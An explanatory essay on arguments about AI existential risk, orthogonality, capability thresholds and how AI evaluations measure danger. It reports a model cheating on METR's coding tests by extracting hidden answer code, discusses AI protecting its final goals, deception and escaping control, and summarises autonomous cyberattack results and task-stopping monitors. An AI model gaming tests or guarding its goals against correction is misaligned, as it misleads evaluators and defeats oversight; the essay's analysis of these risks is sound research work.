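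Häggström is unsure whether a machine that could reflect on its final goal would do so. It would certainly think about intermediate goals, since choosing those well is a large part of being intelligent. People also seem to benefit from occasionally reflecting on their lives, and they do it more than other animals, which might suggest that a superintelligence would do it even more. He calls that wild extrapolation and says the answer may depend on the machine's design. Even if the machine did reject its goal, it might do so too late to help anyone. One LessWrong commenter, who doesn't expect this to happen, imagined a machine that destroys all life, spends 30 million years proving theorems about Go and only then notices that Go doesn't matter.

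The disagreement is over whether a machine could reflect on its goal without revising it. Häggström asks the reader to imagine being a superintelligent paperclip maker that is wondering whether to care about ecosystems instead. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it would judge both goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. Keeping the old goal would usually lead to more. For this reason, Bostrom and others list protecting one's final goal among the intermediate goals that nearly every agent would have.

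There are exceptions, in which an AI changes its final goal because doing so serves that goal. In one of Häggström's stories, a stronger AI that cares about ecosystems captures a paperclip maker and threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find unless the paperclip maker adopts the same goal. In return for the change, it offers to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The paperclip maker calculates that accepting will yield more paperclips, so it really does change its final goal to caring about ecosystems.

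The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been to maximise paperclips. It must have been something like making paperclips until a worthier goal came along. But if any goal that an agent gives up on reflection doesn't count as its final goal, then "agents keep their final goals" is true by definition, and we can't learn from it whether real machines would have final goals at all. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) notes that Bostrom also relies on the possibility of stable, overwhelming final goals when he answers objections to orthogonality.

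Human examples don't settle the matter, because people's goals are hard to identify. Müller and Cannon see a person who gives up paperclips as someone revising a goal. Several LessWrong commenters think that person only wanted paperclips as a means to something else, such as a parent's approval. Häggström suspects that people change their goals because they don't know what they want, and he regards this as a symptom of confusion rather than greater intelligence. One of the two philosophers conceded in the LessWrong thread that they have no theory of how goals are related, or of whether some goal must stay fixed for an agent to judge the rest.

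Häggström dismisses the last possibility, a machine that revises its goal and doesn't act on the new one, because in AI a goal is whatever the system acts towards. Müller and Cannon mean something slightly different, which philosophers call weakness of will, where the machine sees that it ought to stop but has no motivation to. They correctly point out that anyone who assumes this no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. But the machine is no safer, because it could know that killing people is wrong and still kill everyone, even if premise 2 is false.

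### If there are moral facts

In all his replies, Häggström assumes that the machine has no standard except its own goal. He concedes that the replies mostly fail if three claims are true. The first is moral realism, the view that some things are objectively right or wrong. The second is that any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what they are. The third is that an agent that knows what is right is compelled to do it, which philosophers call moral internalism. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, a superintelligent paperclip maker would probably abandon its goal. He admits that in that case his answer to Lindenfors was somewhat circular, because he had assumed that stable final goals are possible.

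Philosophers dispute all three claims, and Häggström himself is sceptical. Moral realism alone would not be enough, since there could be moral facts that a machine doesn't discover, or discovers and ignores. Dung adds that people who argue from realism and internalism to a moral superintelligence misunderstand what internalism implies, because even a motive that always comes with moral knowledge might be weaker than the machine's other motives.

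Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, though Dung mentions Werner Heisenberg as an exception. This gives some appeal to the idea that high intelligence leads to decency. But these scientists also had human feelings and a human upbringing, so their example can't show what intelligence would do without either.

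*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects orthogonality on biological grounds. It argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence develops together with its values. The paper calls the paperclip scenario "highly unrealistic" because the scenario assumes that intelligence and values are absolutely separate. This biological argument may be a good reason to doubt that a mind could have just any goal. It is a weaker reason to expect goals that are good for people, since a tiger's intelligence also comes with values, and those values serve the tiger.

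Objective morality might not favour human survival anyway. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, though they don't advocate it. Häggström cites a passage in which Bostrom supposes that pleasure is the only good. A moral superintelligence would then try to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which would not be human brains. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to maximise pleasure.

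Nobody knows whether the Tall Order is true, so Häggström concludes that the chance that it is lowers the risk without removing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of extinction is 10 per cent if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true, and that it has a 30 per cent chance of being true. The overall risk is then 7 per cent. Häggström's own estimate for the next hundred years is about 10 per cent, and he says he doesn't want anyone to read "nonzero" as "tiny".

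### Russell and Mitchell

The same disagreement over words shaped a public debate earlier in 2021. Russell argued on the Munk Debates podcast that trying to build "true AI" is among the greatest existential risks people now face, and Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against this (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*, 2021).

According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, an essay by a listener, Mitchell said that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people meant by an incomplete instruction. A machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, she argued, so nobody should call it superhuman. Russell replied that a powerful system could pursue goals that are good or bad for people, and that it is very hard to write down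 everything people care about in a single objective. He compared such a machine to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold.

Mitchell argues against premise 2. If understanding and respecting what people want is part of intelligence, then high intelligence can't be combined with just any goal. Russell defends premise 2 by disputing a step Mitchell needs, from the machine's understanding what people meant to its doing what they meant. As a listener who commented on the essay pointed out, an AI might easily tell what its users mean, but it need not correct its own basic goals to match, just as people may learn what their parents wanted them to want and still want something else. Con artists also understand what their victims want without respecting it.

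Even if Mitchell is right about the word "intelligence", that doesn't reduce the danger. A machine that burned up the universe would be just as destructive if everyone agreed that it wasn't "truly intelligent". The essay suggests that Mitchell and Russell should have debated whether a system could be dangerous if it had intelligence in Russell's sense (flexible influence over the future) but not in Mitchell's (something close to being helpful or friendly).

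*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses two words where Mitchell uses one. It uses "intelligence" for optimising within a given goal and "wisdom" for questioning whether the goal is worth optimising. With separate words, people can ask whether the two tend to occur together, which is a factual question that can't be settled by definition.

On a stronger reading of Mitchell's argument, a machine that badly misunderstood what people want might never become powerful enough to threaten everyone, because the same lack of common sense would wreck its other plans. This challenges premise 1, and Müller and Cannon mention a similar worry. But it doesn't rule out a powerful machine that understands what people want and pursues different goals, which is the case Russell needs.

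Mitchell also attacked premise 1 directly. The Computing Community Consortium, a computing research body whose council she sat on, quotes her as saying that superintelligence is not a short-term existential risk because "we are far from reaching that stage". She made this forecast about timing in 2021, and progress since then could prove it wrong without affecting her point about common sense. She added that the most useful thing researchers could do is understand intelligence better, which may be good advice but isn't a reason for calm in the meantime. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) argues that even if intelligence is only a messy bundle of tricks for particular tasks, a machine that had mastered all of them would clearly be dangerous.

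### Danger from general intelligence itself

Everyone discussed so far has traced the danger to a machine with the wrong goals. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, traces it to general intelligence and argues that even a machine with goals we would approve of might inherit the problem. His argument doesn't depend on the orthogonality thesis, so Müller and Cannon's objection doesn't apply to it.

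Klotz starts from the fossil record. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, without anything like general intelligence. The survivors of mass extinctions tended to have small bodies and flexible diets, and palaeontologists don't list intelligence among the traits that helped. Klotz also cites a 2016 study in which mammals with larger brains were at greater risk of extinction, because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters.

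Klotz then describes what he calls the existential risk paradox, in which general intelligence appears to be the only biological strategy that threatens the species that has it. People took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. He doesn't think this was bad luck, because a species that can understand and alter its surroundings deeply enough to cure diseases can also create new ones, and its power to change things grows faster than its ability to foresee the results. A well-meaning artificial general intelligence would have the same problem, perhaps much sooner.

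The fossil evidence is weaker than it looks. Klotz compares humans, a single species, with whole groups of species such as sharks and crocodilians. A fair comparison for sharks would be mammals, or at least primates. No generally intelligent species existed during the great mass extinctions, so they can't show whether general intelligence helps a species survive. Klotz accepts that an advanced species might deflect an asteroid, which he calls the most compelling objection to his view, and he describes his evolutionary argument as suggestive rather than conclusive. The mechanism is more persuasive than the fossils because it requires only that people's power to change the world has sometimes exceeded their foresight.

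This argument can't be restated by replacing "general intelligence" with a list of dangerous abilities. A list that included nuclear weapons and engineered viruses would describe real dangers, but it wouldn't support Klotz's prediction that a general intelligence will keep producing new dangers that aren't on the list. The paradox also depends on which species count as generally intelligent. If elephants and crows do, then some generally intelligent species have never endangered themselves, and the pattern disappears. If only a species with advanced technology counts, humans are the sole example, and the danger may come from technology instead. Whether the argument holds therefore depends on the definition of general intelligence, so Klotz has to supply one.

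Klotz's own account of intelligence makes his argument harder to defend. He rejects definitions that treat intelligence as a property of a system, including Legg and Hutter's, and says that to call something intelligent is to evaluate how it behaves in a particular situation. But he also says that the risk is structural and would reappear in a machine whatever it is made of. If intelligence depends so much on the situation, it isn't clear that we can infer much about software in a data centre from what humans have done on Earth. Klotz acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect and puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build such a machine.

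### Holding one meaning fixed

The argument from goals is easier to repair, because its defenders can choose one meaning and keep it. Häggström chooses instrumental intelligence. He says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal or other, so he counts all of it as instrumental, including the reasoning that led the paperclip maker to care about ecosystems. Instrumental skill also has to be broad, however, or the argument would apply to AlphaGo. A suitable meaning would be skill at reaching goals in the places where people get and keep power, such as computer networks, markets, laboratories and dealings with other people. The argument then becomes:

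1. AI with far more of this skill than people have is a realistic prospect, and it could escape human control.
2. AI that skilled could have goals whose pursuit would kill everyone, and could keep them after escaping.
3. So AI that skilled poses an existential risk.

The first premise now has "could" where Müller and Cannon wrote "would", because a risk doesn't require certainty. In the LessWrong thread, a commenter objected that most people who worry about AI think superintelligence could be out of control, not that it definitely would be. One of the two philosophers replied that they had meant "definitely", but that perhaps the argument didn't require it.

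Müller and Cannon would object that skill this broad includes the ability to move between frames, which should lead a machine to reflect on its goals. They describe a continuum from strictly instrumental intelligence to unlimited reflection, and they doubt that any point on it fits both premises. But if the meaning stays the same throughout, their objection is that the second premise is false because machines with such broad skill would drop their murderous goals, not that the argument equivocates. They would need evidence that reflection tends to improve goals. One of them said in the thread that they assume the results of reflection are "not random", and a commenter pointed out that machines could systematically converge on the view that humans are evil.

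The repaired argument shows that there is a risk, but not how large it is. According to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, people who warn about AI shift between two claims. Bostrom's original arguments support the modest claim that an intelligent machine with terrible goals is possible in theory, but the case for worrying about hostile AI often relies on a stronger claim. This second charge of equivocation concerns the phrase "can go with any goal", not the word "intelligence". The phrase might mean only that nothing rules out a bad goal, or that a bad goal is reasonably likely.

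Instrumental convergence could fill some of the gap, since it would make many harmless-looking goals dangerous. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes it as the claim that instrumentally rational agents with most possible final goals would tend by default to seek power. It also mentions the philosopher Gallow, who accepts that some intermediate goals are convergent but doesn't think power-seeking is one of them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) concludes that none of the leading defences of the thesis establishes a version strong enough for the argument for catastrophe. The coffee robot shows how far apart a weak version and a strong one can be. It has a reason to keep working until it has delivered the coffee, but it doesn't follow that it has a reason to take over the building.

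These disputes are all about goals and how machines come to have them. Both sides can argue about them without being able to compute Legg and Hutter's score, explain how minds learn or settle whether AlphaGo really thinks. They do need to say which skill they mean and how broad it is, and stick to it. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, perhaps even a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly, even if it isn't superintelligent.

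## Testing for dangerous capabilities instead of intelligence

The damage Müller and Cannon accept as possible would come from what machines can do, so a warning could name those abilities without mentioning intelligence. Krakovna recommends this for discussions of catastrophic risk, and CeSIA follows her recommendation in most of its textbook. Krakovna would even replace "superintelligence" with "super-competence".

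Krakovna has other reasons for avoiding the word "intelligence" besides the lack of an agreed definition. People often dismiss impressive new results as not "true intelligence". She thinks they also associate the word more with skill at mathematics than with skill at politics, though a talent for manipulating people may be more dangerous. And "intelligence" is abstract enough to become an ideal that no actual machine could meet, while "competence" leads people to ask what a system can do and how well. She doesn't object to using "intelligence" in other contexts, such as among researchers who want to build machines that really understand the world.

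In her version, the argument for catastrophic risk is that the world is on track to develop generally capable AI in the next few decades, and that such AI is likely to outcompete or overpower people. She points out that humans have driven other species extinct. Some of those animals may have been more intelligent than humans in certain ways, but humans had language and technology.

Krakovna's examples of general capabilities are long-term planning, modelling the world, scientific research, manipulation and deception. She accepts that a system could have one without the others but expects them to develop together, because all of them probably improve as models get larger.

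### Leaving out the dangerous ones

A reader of her proposal asked why anyone would create an AI that is very good at deception, when it would be safer not to. The reader suggested that some ways of creating capabilities are so open-ended that they could produce deception by accident, through instrumental convergence. But the reader thought that people who make this argument are really talking about intelligence again.

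Krakovna agreed that listeners might assume the capabilities are uncorrelated and conclude that developers can choose which ones to build. She thought this objection was fairly easy to answer, because deception arises as a side effect of building language models that are useful to people and good at modelling the world. She also doubted that the word "intelligence" would persuade anyone, since people who believe developers can avoid building deceptive systems often reject instrumental convergence too. Another reader replied that several companies are explicitly trying to build AI that is good at everything.

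Krakovna's answer is convincing for deception, because a system that can predict what people will believe after reading a true sentence can probably also predict what they will believe after reading a false one. The answer doesn't automatically extend to other abilities, such as designing a virus, and each of those needs its own explanation or evidence. Anyone who claims that *all* cognitive abilities will rise together is making a claim about general intelligence, whatever they call it. A third reader suggested keeping phrases like "cognitive ability" for this reason, since "capability" also covers things like the strength of a robot arm, which nobody expects to come with an ability to deceive.

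### From a named harm to a safeguard

Developers put Krakovna's idea into practice with capability thresholds, which are stated levels of a dangerous capability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets them for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself.

OpenAI starts from the harm a capability could cause. According to The Decoder, the company counts a capability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. So a danger that nobody can measure gets no threshold, however serious. OpenAI is still developing tests for several other dangers, including AI systems copying themselves or deliberately underperforming. It deals with persuasion outside the framework, for example by restricting political campaigning with its tools, although persuasion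 is close to the manipulation that worries Krakovna.

The company then works out how a model could lead to severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* calls these descriptions risk scenarios and threat models. The Preparedness Framework sets two levels: High, where a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, where it could open up unprecedented ones. Testers decide which level a model has reached, which determines the safeguards it needs. At the Critical level, safeguards must cover development as well as release.

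In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) followed on 1 September and designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

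- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from only a high-level goal.

OpenAI tested Astra with both benchmarks and expert assessments. In the expert assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and a well-protected operating system, and turned them into working attacks.

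Neither condition mentions intelligence, but they do contain vague terms. They don't specify how many systems count as "many", and OpenAI's published examples from the expert tests are one browser and one operating system, so the verdict took some judgement. Without waiting for certainty, OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

Those safeguards are meant to prevent both misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model itself. When OpenAI tested ways of talking Astra into forbidden cyber assistance, the model refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities and added monitors that can stop a task. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that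 the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead and that OpenAI was rewriting the framework itself. A threshold depends on what a model could do, but the risk also depends on how well the safeguards work, so a threshold isn't an estimate of risk.

### Whether the test measures the capability

ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks in the Astra assessment, tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent, but it might have come across the flaws in its training data, in which case the score would partly reflect memory. OpenAI therefore compiled a set of 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

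OpenAI was worried about construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists have argued for a century about how well intelligence tests measure intelligence, but the same problem applies to any test, including a test of a narrow skill.

A simulated attack, for example, may leave out what makes a real one difficult. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a 32-step simulation of an attack on a company network, ending in a full takeover, and estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the network had no active defenders, and the model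 was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but that it was uncertain whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported 6 successes in 10 attempts for a newer version of Mythos Preview, and 3 in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent for 3 successes and from about 26 to 88 per cent for 6, so chance could explain much of the apparent improvement. This uncertainty may not matter for a threshold, since one success shows that a model can do the task.

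A model's failure on a test proves much less than a success. The first version of Mythos Preview never finished Cooling Tower, another AISI simulation, which involves industrial equipment. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck on the ordinary computers in the simulation. The newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

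In biology, a test can measure something very different from the harm it is supposed to predict. AI models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and researchers worry that they could help beginners acquire dangerous skills. But these benchmarks involve no hands-on work, and they don't show whether a beginner can get good answers from a model and apply them over a long task. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices, which *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes as the largest public trial of its kind. They found no significant difference on the main outcome between novices who used AI models and those who didn't.

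This result counts against inferring directly from benchmark scores that beginners have become dangerous, but it doesn't show that the models were no help. If the two groups were the same size and half of the people without AI succeeded at a task, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 16 percentage points either way. The trial could therefore easily miss a real improvement of ten points. The models also dated from mid-2025, and trained biologists might get more out of them than novices do. Still, the trial tested what people were worried about, namely what a person can do with a model's help, and no measure of the model's own intelligence could have replaced it.

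### The demand for a definition

The computer scientist David Parnas complained in a 2017 article that "artificial intelligence" remained undefined. In *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, a reader, Uri Kartoun, suggested that computer scientists develop an equation for AI risk, like the one the astrophysicist Frank Drake wrote to estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy that might be sending signals. Parnas replied that without a definition of AI, no formula could reliably predict the risk of using it.

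Parnas is right about a formula of that kind. Calculating the risk of AI in general would require deciding whether to count spam filters and chess programs. But OpenAI and AISI weren't trying to calculate that total. AISI can test one model against one simulated network without defining AI, just as an insurer can estimate the risk of fire in one factory without defining "industry". Parnas, too, was concerned about particular programs. He feared that those designed by AI methods rather than from solid mathematical models would be untrustworthy. A tester could check this for a given program by specifying what it should do and counting how often it fails.

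CeSIA objects that people can't measure what they can't define, and can't reliably identify risks they can't measure. It proposes rating each system by the share of people it outperforms and the share of cognitive tasks on which it does so. By this rating, the chess program AlphaZero outperforms everyone on roughly 0.01 per cent of cognitive tasks, and GPT-4 outperforms about half of skilled adults on perhaps 15 to 20 per cent. CeSIA suggests that a system with 90 per cent performance on 30 per cent of tasks might need different safety measures from one with 60 per cent performance on 70 per cent.

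Working out these percentages requires a list of all cognitive tasks and a rule for counting them. If chess is one task, writing could be one task or a thousand. Anyone who draws up such a list is more or less defining general intelligence, which CeSIA had hoped to avoid. The ratings also leave out what matters most for a particular harm, so the hypothetical flaw-finding program would get much the same rating as AlphaZero. A threshold for cyberattacks avoids both problems because it covers only one kind of task, but that also means it provides no warning about the others.

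### One model with several scores

Critics could still argue that capability tests have the same problem as intelligence tests, because even a narrow test can give very different results for the same model.

METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol are a striking example. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then calculates the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task doesn't allow. On one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon depends almost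 entirely on what METR does with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work because leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust.

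A definition of intelligence wouldn't help much here, and it might make matters worse. Legg and Hutter's formula adds up an agent's reward regardless of how the agent obtained it. If the reward is the test score, successful cheating counts as success, which leads to the figure of over 270 hours. But METR wanted to know how much software work the model can do, and a stolen answer is poor evidence of that. The usual method may instead underestimate the model, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Someone assessing the risk of cyberattacks might be more interested in the cheating than in the tasks, since finding ways around a test's restrictions is a worrying skill. The dispute is about what counts as completing a task, which depends on the harm the test is meant to assess.

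METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgment doesn't require choosing one of the three time horizons, but it depends partly on OpenAI's figures. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, but that the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

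The argument over ARC-AGI-3 is harder to separate from intelligence, because ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, designed it to show how far AI is from AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI much as Chollet does, as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan their moves. People can solve all of the games.

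ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what it can remember. With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this is 34 points above its best score with the Standard harness.

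OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar jump for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. When Astra came out, OpenAI announced a score of 99.9 per cent and said the model had reached the benchmark's ceiling. Many reports compared this with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that score came from the Standard harness, as The Next Web admits after making the same comparison.

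Both of Astra's scores are correct for the conditions ARC Prize describes. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. This belief is partly about intelligence, because it treats deciding what to remember as part of the ability the test should measure. One could reply that people don't forget their reasoning between moves, so the Provider Adapter allows a fairer comparison with humans. Chollet's definition doesn't settle this, since it applies to a "system", which could be either the model alone or the model with its memory. The definition of intelligence therefore matters when judging whether Astra is close to AGI. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and adds that its games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of the real world.

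The choice of harness is easier when the question is harm, because criminals don't have to use a standard one. Someone estimating what they could do with a model should test it with the best tools available. In one set of cyber tests, AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task. It says the limit understates what the models can do but lets it compare them over time. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. A low score under artificial restrictions is therefore a poor reason for reassurance. Neither of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores affects the evidence that it can break into a well-protected browser.

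### Perplexity as a general score

Thresholds for named harms can't cover abilities that nobody has thought to test. Partly for this reason, OpenAI's leaders have proposed adding a general score. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants AI developers to compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time:

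$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. L is the log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

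The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists what OpenAI's models could do as their log-perplexity fell. At about 0.99, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. At about 0.91, GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. This is some evidence for Krakovna's expectation that capabilities arrive together. Pachocki's explanation doesn't require a theory of intelligence. He thinks most of what a model can do comes from a single process of learning to predict data, and that later training and prompting draw it out.

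OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* does refer to intelligence, though, calling perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". Brock (2026) objects to this way of talking in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*. He quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that "Intelligence is what the tests test", and argues that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts. But a threshold based on perplexity would be just as useful if perplexity had nothing to do with intelligence, as long as dangerous capabilities become more likely as perplexity falls.

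It is unclear whether the relationship is reliable enough. The evidence so far comes only from OpenAI's models, and outsiders can't verify the company's figures. Pachocki says it wasn't obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which level. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.7, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. According to TechCrunch, as cited in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), he also acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity would also miss the 37 points Astra gained on ARC-AGI-3 from a change of harness, because the change didn't affect how well the underlying model predicts text.

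OpenAI therefore proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations. A developer whose model reached the first threshold would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before going further. OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing, because more capable models have been harder to monitor.

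## Where a definition has to be fixed: forecasts, laws and petitions

We can find out whether a model can break into a web browser by letting it try. But people who predict when AGI will arrive, or who want to ban superintelligence, have nothing to test yet. They have to stipulate a definition, even if nobody agrees on what intelligence is, because otherwise nobody can score the prediction or enforce the ban. Lawmakers often do this, for example when they set a voting age without a theory of maturity. But voting ages rarely differ by more than a few years between countries, while forecasters' definitions of AGI have produced dates more than twenty years apart.

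### Three dates for AGI

Forecasters predicting when general AI will arrive have had very different machines in mind. In July 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events, was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". A few months earlier, the median expert in a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute gave 2050 for AGI.

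| Forecast | What the system has to do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Pass a typed Turing test; score 90% on a test of common-sense language; beat three-quarters of students on the SAT mathematics section, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams; explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, images and audio; assemble a detailed model car from instructions; average 90% on exam questions from many subjects, with at least 75% in each; solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | October 2032 |
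| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

According to Metaculus (2023), a typical college-educated person could easily meet all the criteria for weakly general AI. For the general system, at least some humans could meet each criterion. In both cases a single system has to meet all the criteria, so a combination of a separate chess program, chatbot and robot arm would not qualify.

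Some of the criteria have little to do with how capable a system is. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, so it could get every question right and still not qualify. Chollet would approve of this rule because it stops practice from passing as intelligence. The Turing test for weakly general AI has to be of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, but that contest last took place in 2019, so the forecast date depends partly on whether anyone organises a similar test.

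If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* leaves the decision to a vote among the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. The vote is larger in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), where panellists predicted when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. Turing wanted to avoid a Gallup poll, but even a detailed list of criteria seems to need a small vote to settle disputes.

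The institute also describes its target in two ways. The main text gives the criteria in the table, while a footnote describes AGI as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". A system that outperformed nine out of ten professionals in every office job, but not the best person in most of them, would count as AGI under the main text but not under the footnote.

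The three definitions also can't be ranked from easy to hard. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises Metaculus's definition of a general system as both too strict and too loose. It requires robotics, which is lagging, but not the ability to work independently over long periods or come up with new scientific ideas. A system could therefore meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Conversely, a machine that did every office job superbly but couldn't assemble the model car would meet only the institute's definition.

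Read together, a set of Metaculus forecasts from February 2025 had superintelligence arriving more than a year before general AI. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, the median date for weakly general AI was October 2027. A related question put the first superintelligent AI 42 months later, in April 2031, while the "first general AI system" wasn't expected until July 2032. Adding medians like this isn't strictly valid, and different people may have answered each question, but the forecasters need not have been confused. To count as the "first general AI system", a machine had to be able to put together a toy Ferrari, and it might outthink everyone before it could do that.

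### What the definition explains and what the forecasters explain

The dates in the two Metaculus forecasts from 2026 are about four years apart. Similar numbers of forecasters contributed to each in the same month, so the different criteria probably account for most of the gap.

The eighteen-year gap between October 2032 and 2050 is much harder to break down by cause, partly because the experts' date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance, so the forecasts imply only about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 per cent). Under the same assumption, the experts gave AGI a 75 per cent chance of arriving by 2065. If the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, the overall chance reaches 50 per cent around 2057, which makes the gap larger. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions.

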